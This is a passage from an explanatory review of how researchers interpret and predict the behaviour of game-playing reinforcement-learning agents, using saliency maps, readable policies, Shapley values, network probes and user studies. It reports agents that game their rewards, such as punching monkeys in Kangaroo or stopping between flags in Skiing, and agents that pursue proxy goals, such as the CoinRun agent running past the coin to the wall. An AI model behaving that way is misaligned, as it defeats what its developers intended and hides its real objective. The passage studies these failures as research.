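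| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students also identified the hint pixels as the main thing the flawed agent used. The same share had named the ball when they saw only the ordinary video. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so watching the agents a second time may have helped a little, although the two agents played almost identically. The maps clearly helped, but 13 of the 31 students still didn't pick the control agent. The survey also didn't ask them to predict what either agent would do without the hints.

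Maps can also help explain why an agent plays badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. In the racing game Enduro, an agent responded to distant mountains when it should have been tracking the car ahead. The maps helped the researchers decide what to investigate next, but didn't prove why these agents failed.

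### A dark region is ambiguous too

Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the computer opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map showed a strong response to the agent's own paddle and almost none to the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the predictable game with a precise series of actions.

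That may be right, but the map has another possible explanation. The agent had a memory, and the program blurred only the current frame. If the agent had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball now would change little, even though the agent depended on it. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to change the ball's path or the opponent's behaviour and see whether the agent still returned the ball.

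Researchers who used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour rarely tested their explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps and found 11 that used the maps as evidence about how agents behave. All 46 claims in these papers treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with additional experimental evidence.

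One of the three tests was Rupprecht and colleagues' check on the Seaquest agent that had not learned when to surface. In another, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to it. The agent went past without eating the pellet. In the third, researchers turned a triangular formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left although this no longer worked.

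Many of the other claims would be hard to test. When an agent neared its target in Enduro, its map shifted from the cars to the distance counter, and one paper took this to mean that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another explained that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It isn't clear what observation could prove either claim wrong.

The practice has not changed much since. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

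### Turning a map into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating any claim based on a map in a fixed form:

{things X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For example, strong Breakout agents often knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces behind the wall and scores quickly. The tunnel is often salient, so people say that the agent aims at it. The recommended form of this claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. This version can be tested, because an agent that recognises tunnels should respond similarly to a tunnel in a different place.

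Checking whether an agent relies on a highlighted input requires changing the state of the game, not only the pixels. Blurring a patch produces an image that the game could never draw, so the network's response to it may not mean much. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of Atari games with editable internal states. They could move the bricks in the game's state and then have the game draw the result. Even then, an edit may change more than intended. Moving the player, for instance, may also change its distance from every enemy.

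They tested three claims on agents they had trained themselves, using gradient, blur and object maps.

When the bricks in Breakout were shifted sideways, along with the tunnel through them, the tunnel's saliency fell if they moved left and rose if they moved right. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the saliency should have stayed about the same. The paddle happened to be on the right, which might have explained the difference, but the response still depended on the tunnel's position after the ball and paddle were moved to the far left. Mirroring the scene also changed the saliency pattern.

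The agent therefore had not learned to respond to all tunnels alike. It might still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The test can't rule this out, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. Whether the agent responds only to tunnels in the usual place matters to a developer only if tunnels can appear elsewhere under test conditions.

**The score in Amidar.** The number showing the current score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since a predictable game tends to show the same score at the same point. They altered the displayed score in four ways:

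- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- changing it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because it died early. The map had therefore highlighted something that affected behaviour, and a developer who investigated it would have found a weakness. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern under all four changes. For all three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was below 0.3, so the score's brightness on the map was almost useless for predicting how much a particular change would reduce reward.

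**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as they had seemed to, suggesting that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency on the object maps. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had close to zero effect on saliency.

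The blur maps gave slightly different results. In ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between distance and salience ranging from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was weak for one of them (−0.13) and not statistically significant for the others, so the pattern people thought they saw was faint at best. Whether the agent avoids nearby enemies is a separate question, which someone could test by putting an enemy in its path.

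Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. Researchers still lack a good way to check the maps themselves. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) reports that the field needs objective evaluations based on mechanisms, and proposes the Atari console as a test case because its workings are fully known.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which agents' maps of highlighted inputs came to resemble human gaze as the agents learned. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the agents rely on, because two players can look at the same object for different reasons, for example in Pong.

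### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary neural networks to play Pong from screen images. Saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles as important. A good human player would watch the same three objects, so nothing in the maps looked wrong.

They also trained more readable agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A concept bottleneck forces an agent to base every decision on quantities that people can understand.

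1. A program lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Functions chosen in advance calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these numbers.
4. VIPER converts this network into a decision tree, which becomes the agent's policy.

In ordinary Pong, the readable agents averaged 17.2 points out of 21 and the deep networks averaged 16.4. A human player scores about 14.6, and a player that acts at random scores about −20.7.

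The researchers followed the tree's decisions and found that it moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles, largely ignoring the ball. Kohler and colleagues edited the same shortcut out of their Pong program. The shortcut works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. In samples taken every ten frames over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%, or 99.5% by rank order. The ball also flickers on the screen while the paddle doesn't, so the opponent may be the more reliable guide during training.

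The researchers then made the opponent invisible, though it still played as before and the ball stayed visible. Both the readable agents and the deep networks fell to the level of random play. Networks trained with a different algorithm, deep Q-learning, suffered similar drops.

Hiding the opponent removes the cue, but it also produces a screen unlike any in training. A deep network might fail just because the screen looks strange, since Witty and colleagues found that even one extra filled line could ruin an Amidar agent's performance. A second altered game helps with this problem by keeping every object visible. The opponent stands still after hitting the ball, as in the test of Kohler and colleagues' program, so the shortcut no longer works. Delfosse and colleagues take the results of both games as evidence against relying on the maps.

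To repair the readable agent, they removed the opponent from its list of objects, along with some properties it didn't need, such as colour, and retrained it. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden. The task was therefore possible without the shortcut, and giving the shortcut up did not hurt the agent's performance.

The original map was accurate in that the opponent's paddle did affect the networks. But the paddle would also affect a skilled player who aimed the ball away from the opponent, and the map couldn't distinguish this from using the paddle to locate the ball. The readable tree suggested that an agent might be using the paddle to locate the ball. Because the tree came from a different network, this was only a hypothesis about the deep networks, but it was worth testing because the same shortcut was available to every agent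 in the game. The researchers needed the altered games to find out whether the deep networks used it.

A developer could have come up with the same test without a readable agent by hiding each of the three highlighted objects in turn, which would have been quick. A street scene can have hundreds of objects and many ways to change each one, so a readable agent that points to a particular relationship could save a lot of work there.

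### What a list of concepts leaves out

A readable agent can reveal a shortcut only if the relevant quantities are on its list. For example, a program that lists only the ball and the paddles would leave out the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added. A SCoBot trained on that list couldn't use the hints, so its tree would give no reason to suspect that a deep network did. The saliency map would reveal the hints because it covers the whole image. It therefore makes sense to use a map first to check whether the network responds to anything missing from the list.

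Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that objects aren't enough for every task. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, an agent also needs to know the layout of the maze. They also took their object lists from the game's memory, with almost no errors. To imitate a less reliable detector, they made the program miss 5% of objects and shifted the reported positions by a few pixels. Neural versions of the agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but an agent can cope with random errors more easily than with a detector that always misses the same kind of object.

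Without the relations, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, for the same reason that Kohler and colleagues' programs needed tests comparing two quantities. The choice of relations therefore affects both how well the agent plays and what a person can learn from it.

Readable agents also had problems caused by the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The original SCoBots punched monkeys and scored 2,777 on average, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. They completed it when given an additional reward for approaching the joey.

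Such repairs can introduce new faults. In Skiing, the researchers added a reward based on the skier's position relative to the next pair of flags, hoping that the agent would ski between them. Instead, it learned to stop there, so they had to add a reward for speed as well. Understanding the concepts didn't allow them to predict what a policy trained on the new reward would do.

### Sharing the credit between inputs

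Shapley values are a more principled way to measure how much each input matters. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats the inputs as the players and the probability of an action as the payoff. Each input's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

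They give the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. Each sign shows a direction and a distance. The first says "right, 10 miles" and the car turns right. The next says "left, 2 miles" and the car turns left. For either turn, the share of the direction is

φ(direction) = ½ [p(direction) − p(nothing)] + ½ [p(both) − p(distance)]

where p is the probability of that turn when the car knows only what is in the brackets. To estimate p, the method averages the car's behaviour over all the states it visits that match the known inputs. With no information, the probability of a right turn is 0.5, because the car turns right at one of the two signs. If the direction is known, it is 1. If only the distance is known, it is also 1, because the car always turns right at 10 miles. The share of the direction is therefore ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25, and the distance gets 0.25 as well.

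The two inputs would get equal credit even if the car's software never read the distance. Likewise, the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong would get almost equal credit, because the height of one nearly determines the height of the other. The calculation measures how informative an input is about the agent's action, not whether the network uses it.

Another version of the method fills in unknown inputs with values drawn independently of the known ones. If the car uses only the direction, this version gives the direction 0.5 and the distance 0. But it requires testing the car's response to signs that don't exist, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this version because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. That is reasonable for explaining behaviour in training, but a developer who expects conditions to change often needs to know how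 the agent responds to new combinations, such as the still paddle and moving ball in Pong.

The method also separates an input's effect on an agent's actions from its effect on their results. If both roads from the first sign are equally long, the direction on the sign affects which way the car turns but not how soon it arrives. The direction therefore gets credit for the action and none for the return. The researchers' earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), found that applying Shapley values to an agent's estimates of future reward explains neither its behaviour nor its performance. In noughts and crosses, for example, every game between two perfect players is a draw, so the estimate is always zero and no square gets any credit for it. But when the opponent has two in a row, those two squares have a large effect on what the agent must do next.

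Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every subset of the inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) therefore trains neural networks to estimate them. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 53 states, the estimates were close to the exact values. The method also ran on a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. In one example from that larger game, it gave credit to the recent guesses that narrowed down the code and almost none to an earlier guess that no longer mattered. This looks right, but the game is too large to calculate the exact values and check. Beechey and Şimşek say user studies are still needed to find out whether such explanations help people.

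Developers can't average the values to understand the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's contribution to an action always averages zero over all the states the policy visits. In the road-sign example, a distance of 10 miles adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first sign, and a distance of 2 miles subtracts 0.25 at the second.

The values can also change after release while the policy stays the same. Suppose the car now meets a third sign, "right, 2 miles", as often as the other two, and turns right there. A distance of 2 miles can now go with either turn, so it no longer determines which way the car goes. At the sign "left, 2 miles", the direction's value for the left turn rises from 0.25 to about 0.58, and the distance's value falls to about 0.08. If developers can simulate the expected conditions, they should calculate the values there, because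 values from training may mislead them about which inputs will matter at test time.

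## Can looking inside the network predict how it will act?

Saliency maps and Shapley values relate an agent's inputs to its outputs but leave out the calculation in between. Some researchers study that calculation directly, as others do with language models. They have found parts of networks that respond to coins, cheese or planned moves, and have changed agents' behaviour by editing those parts. They have been less successful at predicting how an agent will fail when its environment changes.

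### From a named feature to a prediction

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In networks that process images, a layer's activations usually form a stack of grids, called channels, that each cover the whole image. A feature is a pattern of activations that accompanies something a person can name, such as a wall.

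Suppose π_up and π_down are networks, and each has an activation that is high whenever the agent is below the top row. Their saliency maps would look alike, but the weights from this activation to the outputs favour "up" in π_up and "down" in π_down. This gives a testable prediction that artificially raising the activation while the agent is in the top row should make π_up try to move up and π_down move down.

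If the check succeeds, it supports a prediction about the lower cells, even if the agent has never visited them. Two problems found in real agents could still make the prediction wrong. The activation may respond to something that merely accompanied the lower rows in training, or other parts of the network may also affect the move.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end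 of the level.

The success rate alone can hide this, because the agent often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the problem, a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

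Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate, which the network outputs alongside the policy. Training uses this estimate to improve the policy, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical test episode, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the end wall.

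This suggests that the agent's goal is the wall. If so, an agent that could walk through the wall should stop there or come back. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The value estimate correctly indicated that the coin didn't matter, but it was a poor guide to where the agent would go. Several of the methods for choosing clips and building decision trees rely on an agent's value estimates, so a developer who uses them on an agent with a separate policy output should check that the value estimates agree with the policy.

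Langosco and colleagues set out to produce a failure of this kind. They found the coin problem by looking at the training levels, where the coin was always at the end, rather than by analysing a network.

### Features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already analysed an agent that played the ordinary version of CoinRun. Its network had five convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and no memory. They found features in the third layer as follows.

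1. Record a few thousand frames of play, with the layer's activations in each.
2. Calculate how much each activation raises or lowers the value estimate. This is its attribution.
3. Use a program to summarise the attributions as a few recurring combinations of channels.
4. For each combination, collect the pieces of the frames that activate it most, and name what they have in common.

The attribution of the activations A is

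A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where F is the part of the network that turns these activations into the value estimate, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The integral averages how sensitive the estimate is to each activation as all of them grow from zero to their actual values. The attributions add up to F(A) − F(0). If the estimate is 0.96 and would be 0.90 with all activations at zero, for example, a coin might account for +0.09 and a buzzsaw for −0.03.

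The features included coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, boxes and walls. Hilton and colleagues used them to investigate why the agent failed about one level in 200. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until it was too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, a platform where the agent was about to land dropped out of view. They also found harmless mistakes. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. These explanations are convincing, but the researchers picked the cases by hand and explained them after the event.

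The researchers then tested the names by editing the network. If v is the combination of channels that represents buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes that combination from what the next layer receives and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the name is right, the agent should start running into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

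| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, but buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The failures increased where the feature names predicted. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the increase in failures involving enemies moving right. But removing the buzzsaw feature did much less damage than making buzzsaws invisible. With further editing, the researchers could get only about halfway to making the agent completely blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so a developer who saw no activity in this feature couldn't conclude that the agent had failed to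 detect a buzzsaw.

### A coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

One of the features responded strongly to coins, and coins usually raised the value estimate. When researchers later moved the coin, this network also ran past it to the end of the level, although someone who had seen only those two findings might naturally have predicted that it would go to a coin wherever it was.

Hilton and colleagues had noticed part of the difficulty, which is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2%, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result, so the credit the coin gets is partly arbitrary. The feature may also depend on its surroundings, since the shape that the network mistook for a coin happened to be next to a wall. In addition, the attributions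 explained the value estimate, which the policy need not follow. The analysis gave a developer a reason to test the agent with the coin and the wall separated, but it could not replace that test.

The researchers found interpretable features only in networks trained on many different levels. They varied the number of training levels, trained two networks for each number, and had two researchers judge how many of each network's features were interpretable.

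| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

The figures are averages of rough judgements. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the link between diversity and interpretability "highly unproven".

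If the link is real, a developer who can't find readable features in a network has reason to doubt that it will perform well on new levels. But readable features don't show that it will handle every change. The networks trained on 100,000 levels did well on both measures, but the coin was at the end of all those levels, so the results don't show how the networks would act if it were somewhere else.

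### Two goals in one maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a simulated mouse to cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

They recorded about 5,000 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point, then looked for properties of the maze that predicted the mouse's choice. Three distances predicted it well: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the point of separation to the cheese. A formula based on these was right in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese.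 The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the walking distance, so the mouse seems to be attracted to cheese that looks close, even if the route is long.

This is a prediction about new mazes, but it didn't come from the network's internals. It also required thousands of runs with the cheese moved, and anyone watching a handful of those runs would have seen that the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese.

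Researchers examined the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. To test whether the rest of the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. If it did, the mouse's choice at the point of separation should stay the same when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and often change when it wasn't. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 11% of cases when the location was the same and in 40% when it was different. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

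Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, was often enough to send the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the target. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% and 3% of the time, respectively. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

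Other edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. These results surprised the researchers, though someone who understood how the network uses these features should have been able to predict them.

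### Reading a plan before the agent carries it out

If a network plans its moves, people who can read its activations could know those moves in advance. Researchers have looked for such plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Nobody programmed the agents to plan. They are of a type called DRC, which has a memory and runs its layers several times before each move.

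In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own route. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed part of the prediction. On the board, the predicted moves formed chains that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The chains sometimes changed after running into an obstacle.

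To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the agent's activations, adding the probe's pattern for "never" at the squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. If the activations they edited are the agent's plan, it should take the long route. It did so in 90% to 99% of cases when the choice was where to walk, depending on the layer they edited, and in 56% to 81% when the choice was where to push a box. With random patterns of similar size, it took the long route in at most 34% of cases on average.

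In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a probe for box movements on difficult standard levels. It predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the activations to match a different move changed what the agent did in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure was 82.5% when they counted a success for any of the three alternative directions and excluded moves that obviously trap a box.

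Other probes could predict the agent's behaviour but were of little use for controlling it. A probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 score of 74.2% (a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions), but edits based on it worked only 5.5% of the time. A developer can still use such a probe to forecast behaviour in familiar levels. Relying on it is riskier when conditions change, because the probe may be using information that correlates with the agent's choice but doesn't affect it.

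Taufeeque and colleagues also investigated why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. They suspected that it does this to gain time for planning. If so, giving it time to compute without moving should make the circles unnecessary. Six such pauses at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced individual circles with pauses of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They had seen the habit before they explained it, but they used the explanation to make new predictions, which were mostly right.

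In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labeled all 96 channels of the agent's memory by hand instead of using probes. They found 59 that represent the future paths of the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To account for the difference in number, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

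The researchers also identified the weights that extend a path from one square to the next. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans failed over longer distances. Making these weights 1.4 times as strong allowed it to solve a 40 × 40 level. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, although a developer would have to validate the modified network as a new policy.

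### How much the internals add to a forecast

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested prediction directly, also in Sokoban, by training a separate network to predict an agent's next five actions. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. For MuZero, an agent that chooses moves by searching through simulated futures, accuracy was 40% when the predictor received only the current state and action, and 87% when it also received the simulated future that MuZero had explored most.

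MuZero produces an explicit plan that anyone can read. The gain was only moderate for two agents without one, DRC and an ordinary agent called IMPALA. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the predictor was using a plan in these agents' activations or just a more convenient description of the board.

They also coloured a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. For DRC and IMPALA, using the activations didn't improve the predictions. The researchers think the agents probably didn't learn to represent the blue square because it had no effect on reward. Warnings are most needed for real hazards that the developer left out of the reward, but agents might not represent those either.

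For these two agents, it worked better to run the policy for five steps in a learned simulation of the game and show the predictor the result. This made their actions even easier to predict than MuZero's were from its plans. When Chung and colleagues made the simulations less accurate, for instance by using a smaller network, action predictions generally worsened more for the simulated agents than for those that plan explicitly. Internal plans are therefore most useful when a good simulator isn't available.

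### Small machines and separate modules

An agent with a memory can respond differently to the same screen at different times, which makes its policy hard to write down. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) presents a way to turn such an agent into a finite-state machine. Small networks compress the agent's memory and observations into a few units. In the version that *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes, each unit can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. The memory can then be in only a limited number of states, so a program can list them all, along with the action for each one and the rule for the next state:

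hₜ₊₁ = Δ(hₜ, oₜ)

where h is the memory state and o is the compressed observation. The program then merges equivalent states.

For agents trained on six Atari games, the machines needed surprisingly few states. The Pong agent hardly used its memory. Other agents ignored the screen and relied only on memory, which means they had learned a fixed sequence of moves. In the twelve-cell grid, a machine with a single state labelled "right" would earn the full 0.8 from the top-left cell, but from the bottom-left it would end up pushing against the right-hand wall until time ran out. A developer who finds a machine that ignores the screen can predict that the agent will not react to any change there, and can test this by changing the start of the game. The machine is only nearly equivalent to the network, so its fidelity needs checking, as with a decision tree.

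Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, changed the training so that the network would divide into parts with separate functions. They gave each neuron a position and penalised connections by

λ Σ log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1)

where w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, dₛ adjusts how much length matters relative to weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm makes one strong connection cheaper than two weak ones with the same total weight. During training, a program also swapped neurons' positions to shorten the important connections.

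In small gridworlds, the networks divided into one module for each axis of movement, such as left–right and up–down. An algorithm could find these modules automatically, and the researchers checked what each one did by changing its weights before running the agent. Modules are easier for a developer to work with than individual neurons. But these networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and stronger penalties moderately lowered success rates. In tasks with moving obstacles, the networks also increasingly prioritized the goal over the obstacles as the penalty rose.

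### Foresight, hindsight and labour

Published papers don't always show whether a prediction came before the result, but the design of each experiment gives a fair indication.

| Result | Prediction or later explanation? | Main labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hilton's failures and false coins | Explanation | Studying individual episodes frame by frame |
| Hilton's blinded agents | Prediction, largely right | Building the feature display and naming features |
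| Langosco's permeable wall | Prediction from the value estimate, wrong | One altered environment |
| Mini's cheese channels | Prediction, partly right | Inspecting 128 channels by eye |
| Bush's redirected plans | Prediction, mostly right | Choosing what to probe for and designing 50 levels |
| Taufeeque's walking in circles | Explanation, then successful predictions | Several experiments, including retraining |
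| Taufeeque's path channels | Prediction, mostly right | Labelling 96 channels by hand, 21 without success |
| Chung's next five actions | Prediction, with large gains only for explicit plans | Up to 50,000 recorded steps per agent |
| Finite-state machines | Description of trained agents | Training the compressing networks |

Most of these are predictions, which is a better record than saliency maps have. But most of the predictions are about how the agent acts after someone edits the network, and a developer wants to know how it will act after the environment changes. Some of the edits also needed tuning. Mini and colleagues adjusted the size of their edits to control the mouse better, and Taufeeque's team searched for the strength that worked best with each probe.

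In the coin and cheese cases, researchers found the failure by moving the object, and the internal analysis either missed it or came afterwards. Moving a coin takes far less work than labelling a network's channels. The analysis would be worth the effort if it narrowed a long list of possible changes to the few that matter, as Hilton's remark about coins and walls could have done. Even the most complete analysis here covers only a network with about 1.3 million parameters that plays a single game.

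## Do explanations help people predict what an agent will do?

Researchers who had studied a network closely made the best predictions from its internals, but most policy explanations are for people who haven't done that. In studies where such people predicted what an agent would do, some explanations improved their predictions and others left them no better than guessing. Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. Few participants were developers, and the questions were rarely about changed conditions.

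### What to ask

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation instead of relying only on ratings of understanding or confidence. They propose four kinds of prediction for developers who want to check an agent.

| Measure | What the person has to predict | Main weakness |
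| --- | --- | --- |
| Next action | What the agent will do next, or over the next few steps | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about behaviour over hundreds of steps |
| Goal | Which of several goals the agent is pursuing | Someone has to write several reward functions and train an agent on each |
| Sub-goal | What the agent is trying to achieve over the next handful of actions | Has no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label the right answers by hand |
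| Change of decision | What change to the state would make the agent act differently | Finding the smallest such change can take a lot of computation |

Some explanations also reveal the answer. A sentence that describes the agent's next action makes the first test trivial, and a counterfactual image does the same for the last test. Readable policies have a related problem. For example, *ReShap* (2026) describes a study that gives people such a policy and asks them to work out by hand which action it selects. This tests whether people can follow the rules, but not whether the rules match the network.

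In the twelve-cell grid, a person could do well on several of these measures without noticing the fault in π_down. The next action in the top row is "right" for both policies, and both appear to have the top-right cell as their goal. If the question is what change would stop the agent from moving right in the start cell, "put it one row lower" is correct for both. The correct answers differ only if the question asks what change would make the agent take a specific action, such as moving down. Putting the agent one row lower makes π_down move down, but no change makes π_up do so.

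Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to check whether people's answers are close to random or biased in some cases. They would also keep the ratings, to check whether people know when they are wrong. Someone with a confident but false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who has seen no explanation.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the goal measure into practice. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people, recruited online, game states with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four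 questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar state during training;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps;
- a sentence describing the agent's next action;
- a saliency map made with SARFA, which marks what matters to the chosen action.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also shows how accurate people were on the answers they felt confident or very confident about, and their average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well they understood the explanation.

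| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Felt understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar training clip | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
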